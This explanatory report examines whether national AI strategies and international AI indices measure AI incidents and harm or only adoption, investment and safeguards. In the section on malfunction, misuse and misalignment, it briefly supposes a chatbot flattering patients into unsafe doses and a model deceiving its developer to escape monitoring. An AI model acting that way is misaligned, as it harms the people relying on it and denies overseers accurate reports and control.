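# Do National AI Indicators Count Safety Incidents or Only Deployment?

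## What is an AI indicator, and what is an AI incident?

An AI indicator is a figure that tracks some aspect of artificial intelligence (AI) in a country or across the world, such as the share of firms that use it, the money investors put into it or the number of laws that govern it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 member countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. For example, a driverless car injures a pedestrian, or a welfare agency's software wrongly stops a family's payments. The word "incident" has the OECD's meaning below. Governments publish many AI indicators, and whether any of them counts incidents depends partly on how broadly one defines both terms.

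The 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, from the OECD and the European Commission, defines an indicator as a quantitative or qualitative measure, derived from observed facts, that can show where a country stands in a given area. An indicator measured at regular intervals can also show the direction of change. A composite indicator combines several indicators into one score. Readiness indices, which rank countries on their capacity to develop, use or govern AI, are composite indicators.

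Saisana and Tarantola (2002), who reviewed composite indicators, wrote that people who design indicators often have to trade scientific accuracy against what they can afford to find out. For AI, information about investments and statutes is usually cheaper to collect than information about harm. Investments and statutes leave records that are easy to collect, but when someone falls ill after following a chatbot's bad advice, there may be no record that mentions AI.

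### Four kinds of indicator

The handbook advises anyone building an index to decide whether each measure describes an input, a process or an output. In its example, research spending is an input to innovation, new products are an output, and only the output belongs in an index of innovation performance. For AI, it helps to separate four kinds of measure.

Inputs are what a country puts into AI, such as money, computing power, data and skilled people. For example, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said at the 2026 AI summit in India that AI firms now receive 61% of the world's venture capital, or $259 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. Activity is how much people and organisations use AI. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a 2026 press release from the Global Center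 on AI Governance, a South African think tank, reports that 53% of the world's population has used generative AI tools. A "deployment indicator" is any number that measures how much AI people build, buy or use.

Safeguards are the laws, policies and institutions meant to govern AI. For example, 73 of 135 countries have adopted a national AI policy or an equivalent, according to the same press release. Outcomes, the fourth kind, are the effects of AI on people and their surroundings, good or bad. They include injuries, wrongful arrests and cancers that doctors catch earlier with AI. Incident counts fall into this category.

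Most well-known indices mix the first three kinds of indicator. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, is typical. It scores 195 countries on 69 indicators under six headings (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). Infrastructure is an input. Public sector adoption is activity, and so is much of development and diffusion. Policy capacity and governance are safeguards. Resilience comes closest to harm, since it covers how a government manages the social, economic and environmental challenges of widespread AI, including how it monitors and prepares for new risks to safety and security. But monitoring and preparation are still safeguards, because a government can do both well without publishing what it finds.

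A country can therefore score well on safety even if nobody measures the harm AI does there. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from Chinese research institutes, ranks 40 countries on 12 dimensions and puts the United States first with 76.0 points out of 100. Countries earn points for safety laws, technical frameworks, national safety institutes, research papers, patents and participation in international summits and statements. None of these points depend on how many people AI injured that year. Only one of the 12 dimensions counts AI incidents, using an OECD collection of news reports.

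The Global Center on AI Governance scored 135 countries on their policies, civil society engagement and enabling conditions. Where a country had an active framework, the Center found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases. It also found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 countries. That finding concerns conduct, but a count of countries doesn't show how often the misuse happened or how many people it affected.

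Comparing safeguards with activity does not measure harm either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with deployment. That is a reason to worry about harm, but it does not show whether harm is rising, falling or staying level. The handbook lists the general danger among the drawbacks of composite indicators, which may lead to inappropriate policies if they ignore dimensions that are difficult to measure.

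### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD's definition comes from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, who drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An incident can be a single event, a circumstance or a series of events. The AI system may lead to the harm directly or indirectly, and the harm must fall into at least one of four classes:

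- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

These classes are broad enough to include a ruined reputation, a financial loss and even copyright infringement during the training of an unreleased model. To distinguish the most serious cases, Perset and Aranda add two narrower terms. A serious AI incident involves death, serious harm to health or comparably serious damage of the other types. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

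An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Near misses, events that almost caused harm, count as hazards under the OECD scheme, so they are not included in the incident total.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in November 2020 and now belongs to a non-governmental group called the Responsible AI Collaborative, defines an incident differently. Its definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. "Alleged" means that the editors record publicly documented claims without ruling on them. The test for "near harm" is fairly strict, and *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) illustrates it with a robot. If the robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event is a near harm, because something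 outside the system prevented the injury. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually isn't a near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked. The database puts harm that has yet to occur or be detected in a separate category, the "issue".

The database would therefore count the case of the worker who cuts the power as an incident, while the OECD would count it as a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions still differed. Most policy definitions, including those of the OECD and the European Union's AI Act, require that harm occurred, while broader ones also include events that could have caused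 harm.

A count of incidents can be much larger than a count of harmful events. An early classification of 100 entries in the AI Incident Database has 41 under "harm caused", 15 under "near miss" and 44 under "unclear/unknown", so as many as 59 may not have caused harm.

### Malfunction, misuse and misalignment

Malfunction, misuse and misalignment can all lead to the same injury. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to swallow a dangerous dose of a medicine. In a malfunction, the system fails at the task its makers gave it, perhaps by confusing two drugs with similar names. In misuse, a person causes the harm, such as a seller of quack remedies who tampers with the chatbot's instructions so that it recommends the seller's product. In misalignment, the system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a chatbot trained on users' approval might learn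 to tell patients what they want to hear, including that a large dose is fine.

The OECD definition covers all of these cases because it is based on harm. Perset and Aranda write that the harm can come from a system's development, use or malfunction, and they include misuse, whether intentional or not, under "use". Neither the definition nor the AI Incident Database's guide lists misalignment separately. In the guide, Atherton and McGregor offer editors three overlapping lenses: misuse, failure and security. They describe failure as harmful behaviour contrary to the intended task or to reasonable expectations, which would cover both the flattering chatbot and the one that confused two drugs. An investigator can tell these two apart only with evidence about how the developer trained the system and how it behaves under testing, which a patient's complaint or a newspaper story will rarely contain.

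Misalignment can also occur without harm. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring may injure nobody, and the deception would then count as a hazard at most under the OECD scheme. Of the definitions Sidhu and colleagues compare, the closest to misalignment is in SB 53, a California law on the most capable models. The law makes such deception reportable when it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

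### One chatbot, several totals

Suppose the chatbot gives its dangerous advice to 1,000 people. Three of them follow it and are injured, and the press reports one of those cases. Different organizations could count 1,000 incidents, three, or one, depending on whether they include every instance of the advice, only the injuries, or only the injury reported in the press.

| Way of counting | What enters the count | Total |
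|---|---|---|
| Harm events plus everything that could have caused harm | Every dangerous answer | 1,000 |
| OECD definition, one incident per injury | Three injuries | 3 |
| OECD definition, the whole episode as a "series of events" | One episode | 1 |
| AI Incident Database, all three injuries public | One incident and its repeats | 1, with 2 variants |
| AI Incident Database, one injury public | The press case | 1 |
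| OECD news monitor | The press case | 1 |
| Any press-based count, if no newspaper takes up the story | Nothing | 0 |

The first row follows from the working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which covers events that could have resulted in harm but did not. Read literally, this definition makes the other 997 answers near misses. Under the OECD scheme, they would count as hazards, either 997 separate ones or one continuing hazard.

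The next two rows come from a single definition. Perset and Aranda wrote "series of events" partly to allow for small incidents that accumulate into a serious one, but the definition doesn't specify when three injuries count as one incident and when they count as three. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, noting that nobody has settled how to count the harm from one model when it is spread across many people or deployments.

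The AI Incident Database records some repeated failures as "variants", which are further incidents with the same system, the same causes and similar harms. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because repeated failures, such as a facial recognition system at a checkpoint misidentifying one person after another, would soon overwhelm human editors. Grouping the repeats under one record saves labour and suits a database meant to help people learn from failures. However, the number of records doesn't show how many people were hurt, since one record may stand for one victim or for thousands. Grouping is the default, but editors may open separate incidents where it would hide distinct actors, places or consequences.

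Most of the 997 uninjured people would not appear in this database. Atherton and McGregor usually classify a wrong answer that no one relies on as an issue or a product error. But if a patient tried to buy the dangerous dose and a pharmacist refused to sell it, that would be a near harm and could count.

The OECD's monitor applies the OECD definitions to news coverage, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the published cases are likely only a subset of the total. In this example, reporters found one of the three injured patients. An incident's reporting probability is the chance that it enters a given count, and this chance can change while the harm stays the same. If reporters had found the other two patients, a count with one entry per injury would have tripled without anyone else getting hurt.

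A count is also hard to interpret without a measure of exposure, the amount of use during which an incident could occur. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Suppose the chatbot held one million medical conversations in the year, with three injuries, for a rate of 3 per million. If it holds ten million the following year and 15 people are injured, the count rises fivefold but the rate halves to 1.5 per million. Both measures matter because hospitals have more patients to treat even though each conversation is safer.

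The choice of exposure also matters. Dividing the same three injuries by the 1,000 dangerous answers gives 3 per thousand, which measures how often bad advice leads to injury, not how often the chatbot gives bad advice. Aviation has long had workable denominators. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

Neither the count nor the rate measures severity. Whether three patients get rashes or three patients die, the count is three incidents and the rate is 3 per million. If one patient died and the other two recovered within a day, all three cases would be incidents under the OECD terms, and the death would be a serious incident. Perset and Aranda list other dimensions a reporting system might record, such as whether the harm is reversible and whether it recurs.

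### The test for an official incident indicator

To qualify as an official AI incident indicator, a number must record harm that occurred, as opposed to risk, preparation or use. A government or intergovernmental body must publish it regularly, because a single figure cannot show a trend, and must state its method, so that outsiders can see what was counted and notice when the rules change.

An official survey of how many firms use AI can meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth. The AI Incident Database fails the first because no government or intergovernmental body runs it, and its total includes near harms. The OECD's monitor is harder to classify because an intergovernmental body runs it, its method is public and it updates daily. But the figure that Cormann quoted in India, a rise from 92 to 324 a month between 2022 and 2025, combines incidents with hazards, so it is not a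 count of harm that occurred. A monthly count of incidents alone could meet all four conditions and still leave out two of the chatbot's three victims.

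## What do national AI strategies measure?

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for how its country will develop and use AI. Many strategies include numerical targets to reach by a given year, or indicators that officials track without committing to a result. If a government counted AI incidents as part of its general AI policy, the count would probably appear in these documents. The headline figures in the strategies and progress reports below cover adoption, computing power, investment and skills, and none measures harm.

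### The European Union

The EU has the most formal system. Its Digital Decade Policy Programme, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in December 2022, sets targets for 2030, including that at least 75% of enterprises use cloud computing, big data or AI. The law requires only "one or more of" the three, so a firm that rents cloud storage and uses no AI counts. Officials nonetheless tend to compare AI use alone with the 75%. The Digital Decade Board, a group of national officials who advise the European Commission on the programme, does so in *A common orientation for the Review of the Digital Decade Policy Programme* (2026), which contrasts the 19.9% of firms that used AI in 2025 with a 75% target.

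The Commission defines indicators for these targets and reports on progress every year. Member states supply the statistics and draw up national roadmaps, and a country that strays far from its expected path may have to enter a formal dialogue with the Commission. The targets cover skills, networks, semiconductors, start-ups worth over $1 billion and online public services, among other things, but none sets a figure for AI incidents. Harm appears only in the programme's general objectives, which include minimising the negative social and environmental effects of digital technology and improving resilience to cyberattacks.

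The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) tracks 12 indicators over four years. AI adoption grew the fastest, from 7.7% of firms in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025. The report also includes survey results showing that about four in five Europeans think AI should be carefully regulated for safety even if that slows developers down, and that 87% see online manipulation, including deepfakes, as a threat to democracy. These survey results measure concern, which can rise after one well-publicised scandal or fall as people get used to a technology, regardless of changes in the amount of harm.

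The adoption rate comes from a survey of businesses with at least ten employees. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, uses the same survey design in every member state. *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of the results by the telecoms company TIM, reports that 42% of these businesses use AI in Denmark and 16.4% in Italy.

An adoption rate is a poor measure of exposure because it does not reflect how much each firm uses AI. A firm where one employee translates emails with AI counts as one adopter, and so does a bank that screens every loan application with it. If the bank doubles its lending, exposure rises but the adoption rate stays the same. So even if the EU had an incident count, dividing it by the number of firms that use AI would not give a good incident rate.

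The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) mainly aims to raise AI adoption. It encourages companies and public bodies to adopt an "AI first policy", which means considering AI whenever they are solving a problem. The Commission is putting about €1 billion into the plan. It also promised an AI Observatory, which will develop indicators of AI's impact, track changes in the labour market and help the Commission propose a target for public and private investment.

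The European Commission has described the Observatory's work mostly in terms of use, though "impact" could include harm. Its news page describes the Observatory as a way to "monitor and boost the uptake of AI in key sectors". The Observatory will draw on existing official statistics about AI adoption and other statistics on AI's effects on society that Eurostat and member states already publish. JRC's *AI uptake* describes similar work already under way at the Commission's research centre, which tracks how, where and how fast people adopt AI applications.

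The strategy comes closer to measuring harm in its plans for healthcare. A new network of experts will write guidelines for hospitals, including on how to monitor AI tools once they are in use. This monitoring could help a hospital notice that its software is missing tumours, but the Commission has not linked it to a national or European count of such failures.

Industry criticised the strategy for having too few numbers, but the numbers industry wanted were also about adoption. In a statement from EAIF (2025), Daniel Abbou of the European AI Forum welcomed the Observatory as a way to measure progress in AI integration and called for binding targets to go with it.

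### China and Japan

China's targets are the most ambitious. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued a guideline on the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare, public administration and international cooperation. The target for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents is more than 70% by 2027, according to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It rises to more than 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025).

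It isn't clear what these percentages refer to. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that China gave no guidance on how to measure penetration. A rate of 70% could mean that 70% of new phones come with an AI assistant, that 70% of people own a device with one, or that 70% of companies run AI agents. A country could reach 70% on the first measure years before the third. Without a stated method, the figure would not qualify as an official indicator, even of deployment.

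Japan's cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, under a law passed that year. Kyodo News' *Japan aims to raise usage of AI to 80%* (2025) reported the targets in a draft from earlier that month. About 25% of individuals used generative AI in the 2024 fiscal year, and the government wanted to raise this to 50% and eventually to 80%. It also wanted to attract 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) of private investment in AI infrastructure.

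Japan's draft plan also included measures to reduce AI's risks. The OECD's summary of the plan lists AI governance as one of four areas of action, along with provisions for follow-up and monitoring. However, Japan's headline numbers concern use and investment.

Japan's 25% is the share of individuals who use generative AI, while the EU's 20% is the share of firms that use any kind of AI. China's rate seems to count devices and software. Because these measures differ, a government that wanted to compare its incident rate with another country's would first need a common measure of use.

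### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan, launched in January 2025, contains 50 actions. A year later, the government's technology department, DSIT, reported in the infographic for its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) that computing capacity for AI had grown from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second), against a 2030 target of 420. The department also counted £68 billion in pledged investment, five designated zones for AI infrastructure and 200,000 students on AI-related higher education programmes. *UK government's AI progress update* (Kaura, 2026) mentions a further goal of teaching AI skills to 10 million workers by 2030.

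DSIT said it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. Some of the actions concern safeguards. The government had completed only part of its regulatory work, according to MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026). The work included funding for AI assurance (the testing and auditing of AI systems), money for regulators to improve their skills, and a consultation on a scheme to approve AI products faster. A count of completed actions shows whether the government did what it promised, but not whether AI products became safer.

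One of the UK's figures would be useful for measuring harm because, unlike an adoption rate, it measures exposure. Kaura reports that AI-assisted diagnosis now plays a part in a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. But this figure would be the same whether the software contributed to a missed diagnosis in one scan out of 10,000, which would affect 240 patients, or one in 1,000, which would affect 2,400.

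The UK government also surveys businesses about AI. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* covers how widely firms use AI, what helps or hinders them, and how they believe it has affected measures such as revenue and productivity. The survey therefore covers outcomes as well as adoption, but only outcomes for the business. A retailer whose chatbot gave customers wrong information about refunds could still truthfully report that AI had cut its costs.

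### The United States and other countries

The United States has no national target for AI adoption. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mostly a list of recommended actions for federal agencies. Some of these concern incidents. For example, the plan recommends adding AI to the playbooks that government security teams follow when responding to a cyberattack. It does not recommend that any agency publish a regular count of incidents.

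Adoption data come from a Census Bureau survey that regularly asks a sample of American businesses whether they use AI. Federal agencies also publish inventories of their own AI uses, which are more informative than an adoption rate because each entry describes a particular system and its purpose. Agencies must also report whether their high-impact systems meet certain requirements, such as an impact assessment. If a benefits agency uses AI to detect fraud, the public can learn that the system exists and which safeguards apply to it, but a standard entry doesn't include how many people the system wrongly flagged.

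Smaller or poorer countries often set targets for inputs. For example, Singapore's 2023 strategy aims for 15,000 AI practitioners, and the IndiaAI Mission of 2024 aimed to provide at least 10,000 of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models.

The best comparison of earlier strategies is a Brazilian study, *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025), which covers 13 countries, 12 of which had a strategy or something similar. Only five of the 12 relied systematically on indicators: Germany, Argentina, Canada, South Korea and Mexico. Argentina had more than 70 indicators but did not name the sources of its data. India's 2018 strategy had no performance indicators, and Britain's strategy at the time left them for later.

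South Korea's 2019 strategy used measures such as competitiveness in AI technology, AI's economic effect and funding for start-ups. Canada's indicators included the number of AI companies, government investment and public sentiment about AI. The sentiment indicator, like the European polls, can reflect worry about harm but does not measure harm itself.

In the table, "none found" refers only to the material named in the second column. A health or transport ministry may hold figures on AI failures that its country's AI strategy leaves out.

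| Country | Document or list | Main numbers | Safeguard indicator | Incident or harm indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Digital Decade targets (2022) and the 12 indicators in the 2026 progress report | 75% of enterprises using cloud, big data or AI by 2030 | None found | None found |
| EU | Apply AI Strategy (2025), plans for the AI Observatory | Investment target to follow | None found | None found |
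| China | "AI Plus" guideline (2025), penetration targets | Over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 | None found | None found |
| Japan | Draft AI Basic Plan (December 2025), headline targets | 50%, then 80%, of individuals using generative AI; 1 trillion yen of private investment | None found | None found |
| UK | Headline figures one year into the Action Plan (January 2026) | 420 exaFLOPs by 2030; 10 million workers trained by 2030 | Regulatory tasks, within the 38 of 50 actions met | None found |
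| US | AI Action Plan (July 2025) | No adoption target | No numerical indicator | No count, though the plan recommends better incident response |
| South Korea | 2019 strategy, indicators that Pelissari and colleagues list | Competitiveness, economic effect, open data, start-up funding | None found | None found |
| Canada | 2017 strategy, indicators from the same study | AI companies, spending, investment, skills migration, public sentiment | None found | None found |
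| India | 2018 strategy, assessment in the same study | No performance indicators | None found | None found |
| Brazil | 30 indicators that the same study proposes | Firms using AI, patents, researchers, investment and others | "Ethical pillars in AI" | None found |

### How a Brazilian team chose its indicators

Pelissari and colleagues did their study to help revise Brazil's national AI strategy, which has nine themes and about 50 planned actions. They wanted a method that any government could use to decide what to monitor. Their method shows how a framework can omit harm without anyone deciding to exclude it.

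In the first of the method's two main steps, the researchers looked for indicators that were relevant and feasible. They began with 56 candidates from a Brazilian research organisation with ties to the science ministry. These covered the use of AI, research output, training, jobs, international agendas, regulatory debates and technological trends. They then counted how many of the 12 foreign strategies contained each indicator. They sorted the candidates into irrelevant, prevalent and highly prevalent by comparing each indicator's frequency with the average and spread for the whole list.

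Nine candidate indicators were highly prevalent: the number of companies using AI, research collaborations, patents, researchers, publications, postgraduates, postgraduate programmes, technical programming courses and the AI skills that employers ask for. The researchers then added 21 indicators from the foreign strategies that were not on the original list. Most of these concern money, start-ups, computing centres and training. A few are social, such as the share of women and minorities working in AI, the number of social projects, public sentiment, and "ethical pillars in AI".

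None of the resulting 30 indicators concerns harm. "Ethical pillars" comes closest, but it is a safeguard.

In the second step, the researchers matched the indicators to the strategy's themes to see whether any theme lacked a measure. They marked each pair yes or no. A finer comparison with every planned action would have taken between 1,350 and 4,050 manual checks.

Each theme has at least one indicator, but some indicators are only loosely related to their themes. The theme of "legislation, regulation and ethical use" has five: the number of companies using AI, the number of AI start-ups, investment in start-ups and smaller firms, the number of companies with research departments working on AI, and ethical pillars. Ethical pillars is also the only indicator for public security. A wrongful arrest caused by faulty facial recognition would not change any indicator on the list.

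The researchers also used the matching to look for gaps in Brazil's strategy, and found three indicators that fitted none of its themes: revenue from AI products, young research groups and large computing centres. These are gaps relative to what other countries measure. The method can't reveal something that no country measures, because the list includes only indicators from the original candidates or the foreign strategies. Even if the original list had included "injuries involving AI", its frequency abroad would probably have been zero, and the researchers would have classed it as irrelevant.

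The researchers also classed several narrower measures of use from the original list as irrelevant because few other strategies had such specific indicators. These included AI in health facilities and in public safety, where a failure can do serious damage. Copying common practice is a sensible way to get comparable statistics, but it also copies any omissions.

### Why adoption dominates

Most AI strategies are mainly industrial policy. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) presents AI as a response to population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. The European Commission hopes AI will raise productivity and make European companies more competitive. A government that promotes AI to fix slow growth will naturally want to know how many people are using it. Harm then matters mostly as an obstacle to adoption, since people may avoid products they don't trust. The Apply AI Strategy's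 section on trust, for example, presents uncertainty about the AI Act as slowing adoption.

Adoption is also easy to measure. Statistical offices already had business samples, questionnaires and legal powers to collect data before AI became popular, so they only had to add some questions. Pelissari and colleagues recommend starting from available data, such as censuses and government reports, and choosing indicators that are easy to acquire and update. The Digital Decade Board also wants new indicators to use existing data where possible, and to follow a "one-in, one-out" approach so that monitoring does not become a burden. These rules are reasonable for any one indicator, but together they favour whatever governments already count.

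Harm is hard to measure with a business survey. A manager usually knows whether the company bought an AI system, but may not know whether it hurt anyone. Those harmed are often outside the company and may not know that AI was involved. A rejected job applicant, for instance, rarely learns whether a person or a program read the application. Companies also have less reason to be frank about injuries than about software purchases, especially if disclosure could lead to a lawsuit.

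The survey also has no obvious alternative. A hospital or medical regulator handles a misread scan, a financial or equality regulator handles a discriminatory loan decision, and a labour inspectorate handles a factory robot that injures a worker. Each may record the event under its own categories, with no field for AI. A ministry that wanted a national total would have to persuade all of them to add an AI field and define it the same way.

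The Board's proposals suggest that the lack of data matters a great deal. It recommends that the EU gradually develop indicators of digital technology's environmental footprint, perhaps including the net carbon emissions of data centres, citing the growth of AI as one reason. Carbon emissions are a bad effect of AI, so the Board is not opposed to tracking such effects, and it points out that EU energy law and existing reporting requirements could supply the data. It is more cautious about cybersecurity because outcomes are hard to measure directly, and it prefers to build on an index that the EU's cybersecurity agency already produces. The new indicators it suggests for AI itself cover data quality, AI literacy, governance and use in healthcare, but not incidents.

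### Could strategies leave harm to regulators?

One can argue that none of this is a problem, because a strategy is meant to promote AI and regulators deal with its dangers. The Board makes a version of this argument when it recommends that Digital Decade targets concentrate on areas that EU legislation doesn't cover. On this view, a second count of AI incidents would duplicate work that belongs under the AI Act.

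There are good reasons for the bodies that write AI strategies not to collect incident reports themselves. A medical regulator can judge better than a technology ministry whether software caused a patient's injury. A body whose job is to spread AI also has an interest in finding few problems with it, and the AI Observatory would be in that position because its task is both to monitor adoption and to boost it. Including incident targets in a strategy could do damage too. If a minister promised to halve the number of reported AI incidents, the easiest way to succeed would be to discourage reporting.

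But the argument only works if regulators collect and publish the data. In October 2025, the European Commission wrote that a significant number of member states had not yet set up the authorities responsible for the AI Act. It later announced that amendments known as the AI Omnibus would enter into force on 27 July 2026 and extend some of the timelines. During this period, the Commission could report that AI use had risen by 48% in a year, while some countries lacked the authority meant to oversee it. The UK government also finished its first year with part of its regulatory programme incomplete.

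Specialised regulators may also miss incidents that fall between their areas. A general chatbot can give medical, legal and financial advice in one conversation, but it may not legally be a medical device or a financial service. Adding up the regulators' counts would leave out such cases and count twice any incident that two regulators recorded.

A strategy can also include figures that others collect. The EU's annual progress report takes its adoption rate from Eurostat, and the Board is willing to borrow a cybersecurity index even though the EU has laws on cybersecurity. The Commission could include a regulator's incident total next to the adoption rate once a regulator publishes one.

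## Do international AI rankings include harm in their scores?

Most international rankings don't include harm, though they draw on data from many sources and could include it even where national strategies leave it out. Items with names like "responsible AI", "ethics" or "governance" usually measure policies or publications. Of the indices below, only the *Global Index for AI Safety* and the AGILE Index, both from Chinese research institutes, clearly count AI incidents. The AGILE Index takes points away from countries with more recorded incidents.

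### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index in February 2026 to assess how far its member countries have carried out its Recommendation on AI. The Recommendation dates from 2019 and includes five pieces of policy advice for governments, which the OECD uses as the index's five policy areas:

- investing in AI research and development;
- fostering an inclusive ecosystem that enables AI;
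- shaping a governance and policy environment that enables AI and works across borders;
- building skills and preparing for changes in the labour market;
- cooperating internationally on trustworthy AI.

The index has 28 indicators, all specific to AI, according to the OECD's technical paper (2026). *Monitoring international legal regulation trends to develop legislation in the digital economy* (Girich, Ermokhin and colleagues, 2026), a review from Russia's Gaidar Institute, names several of them, including high-quality scientific publications, patent applications, fibre-optic connections, data centres with AI chips, government use of AI, the inflow of AI specialists, and regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. None of these is an incident count. The review doesn't name all 28 indicators, so one of the others could be an incident count, but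 the design of the index makes that unlikely.

An early project page, OECD's *AI Index*, described a broader framework that would draw on all ten of the organisation's AI principles and assess whether AI policies and practices were trustworthy and good for people and the planet. Five of those principles concern AI systems themselves, including safety and respect for human rights, and the other five are recommendations to governments. The finished index has a component for each recommendation but none for the principles about AI systems, where a count of injuries would fit best. The OECD says the index focuses on policies, institutions and other matters relevant to carrying out the Recommendation.

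The OECD already collects incident data, but in a separate project. OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* lists the index and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which tracks news reports, as separate tools. In his speech in India, Cormann described incident tracking as a way to classify risks and the index as a way to compare countries, according to Digital Watch.

The OECD could add incidents to its index later. The index is modular, so the OECD can add new indicators as they become available, according to НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary from Ukraine's national repository of academic texts. The OECD plans to update the index every year and warns readers to compare years carefully because the indicators and data may change.

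Adding incidents would raise the problem of how to score them. Girich and colleagues show how the indicator for AI data centres is scored. They convert a country's chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and divide by the population aged 15 to 64. Switzerland has the most, about 2,943 per million, and scores 1. Britain has 10.9 per million and scores 0.0037. On a scale like this, one extreme country determines how high the others score. If the OECD scored incidents the same way, but reversed the scale so that fewer incidents earned a higher score, one country with a very high count would push most of the others close to a perfect score.

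The OECD doesn't intend the index as a ranking, but readers can easily turn it into one. For example, Girich and colleagues report which countries came first in each area, including the United States for infrastructure and Luxembourg for international cooperation.

### Readiness and responsibility indices

Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts AI indices into two groups. The first emphasises AI development and adoption, and countries' economic or technical preparedness for AI. The second covers governance, ethics and democratic values, and assesses whether and how countries are developing policy frameworks for responsible AI. The first group mostly measures inputs and activity and the second measures safeguards, but neither is about outcomes.

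Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool combines measures of safety incidents and deployment. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country. It compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars: research and development, responsible AI, the economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. The tool's next update used the same indicators, according to a review of AI indices in the July 2025 AGILE report.

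The responsible AI pillar relies on measures such as the number of papers that a country's researchers submit to conferences on subjects like fairness, privacy and safety. These papers may help prevent harm, but their number doesn't measure how much harm occurs. For example, if a country's banks began rejecting loan applicants because of biased software, its researchers might write more papers about fairness, which would raise the country's score for responsible AI.

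Fattorini and colleagues recognise that their measures are incomplete. They included the responsible AI pillar to emphasise its importance and to encourage researchers to develop better measures, but gave it a lower weight because data were limited. Users of the tool can change the weights, but those who care mainly about harm can only give more weight to the existing indicators. Data are still limited. Stanford HAI's 2026 report covers AI incidents in its chapter on responsible AI, but says that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist.

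Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index also rewards safeguards. Its high scorers tend to have clear national strategies, defined lines of accountability and ethical or human-rights frameworks for AI in the public sector, according to CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*. According to the index, many governments struggle to recruit and keep AI experts, which limits their ability to oversee the systems they buy. This staff shortage can lower a country's readiness score, but any harm the government overlooks as a result would not directly lower the score.

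The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries with 29 indicators. Fattorini and colleagues say these concern technological infrastructure, research communities, adoption by industry and government support, none of which measures harm. The Global AI Index, from the British news company Tortoise Media, ranks countries on implementation, innovation and investment, and Fattorini and colleagues count 122 indicators for 83 countries in it. Tortoise has since added indicators on AI ethics, according to the review in the AGILE report. These could cover a country's guidelines, research or scandals, and only a measure of scandals would provide much information about harm.

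Two indices focus on responsibility. The Global Index on Responsible AI, from the Global Center on AI Governance, examines conduct as well as policy, but it reports the number of countries with government misuse, not the number of cases. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranks the AI policies and practices of 80 countries. At almost 1,500 pages, it can describe particular abuses in detail, but it doesn't count how often they happen.

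In the table, "none found" applies to the indicators and descriptions discussed in this section and the first, not to every item in each index.

| Index | Coverage | Items closest to safety or responsibility | Harm in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI Index (2026) | 38 countries, 28 indicators | Governance and policy environment, including sandboxes | None found |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (2024) | 36 countries, 42 indicators | Conference papers, AI laws and strategies | None found |
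| Government AI Readiness Index (2025) | 195 countries, 69 indicators | Governance, monitoring of risks | None found |
| AI Preparedness Index | 174 countries, 29 indicators | Government support | None found |
| Global AI Index | 83 countries, 122 indicators | AI ethics | None found |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 135 countries | Policies, civil society, enabling conditions | Evidence of government misuse, but no count of cases |
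| AI and Democratic Values Index (2025) | 80 countries | Policies and practices | No count found |
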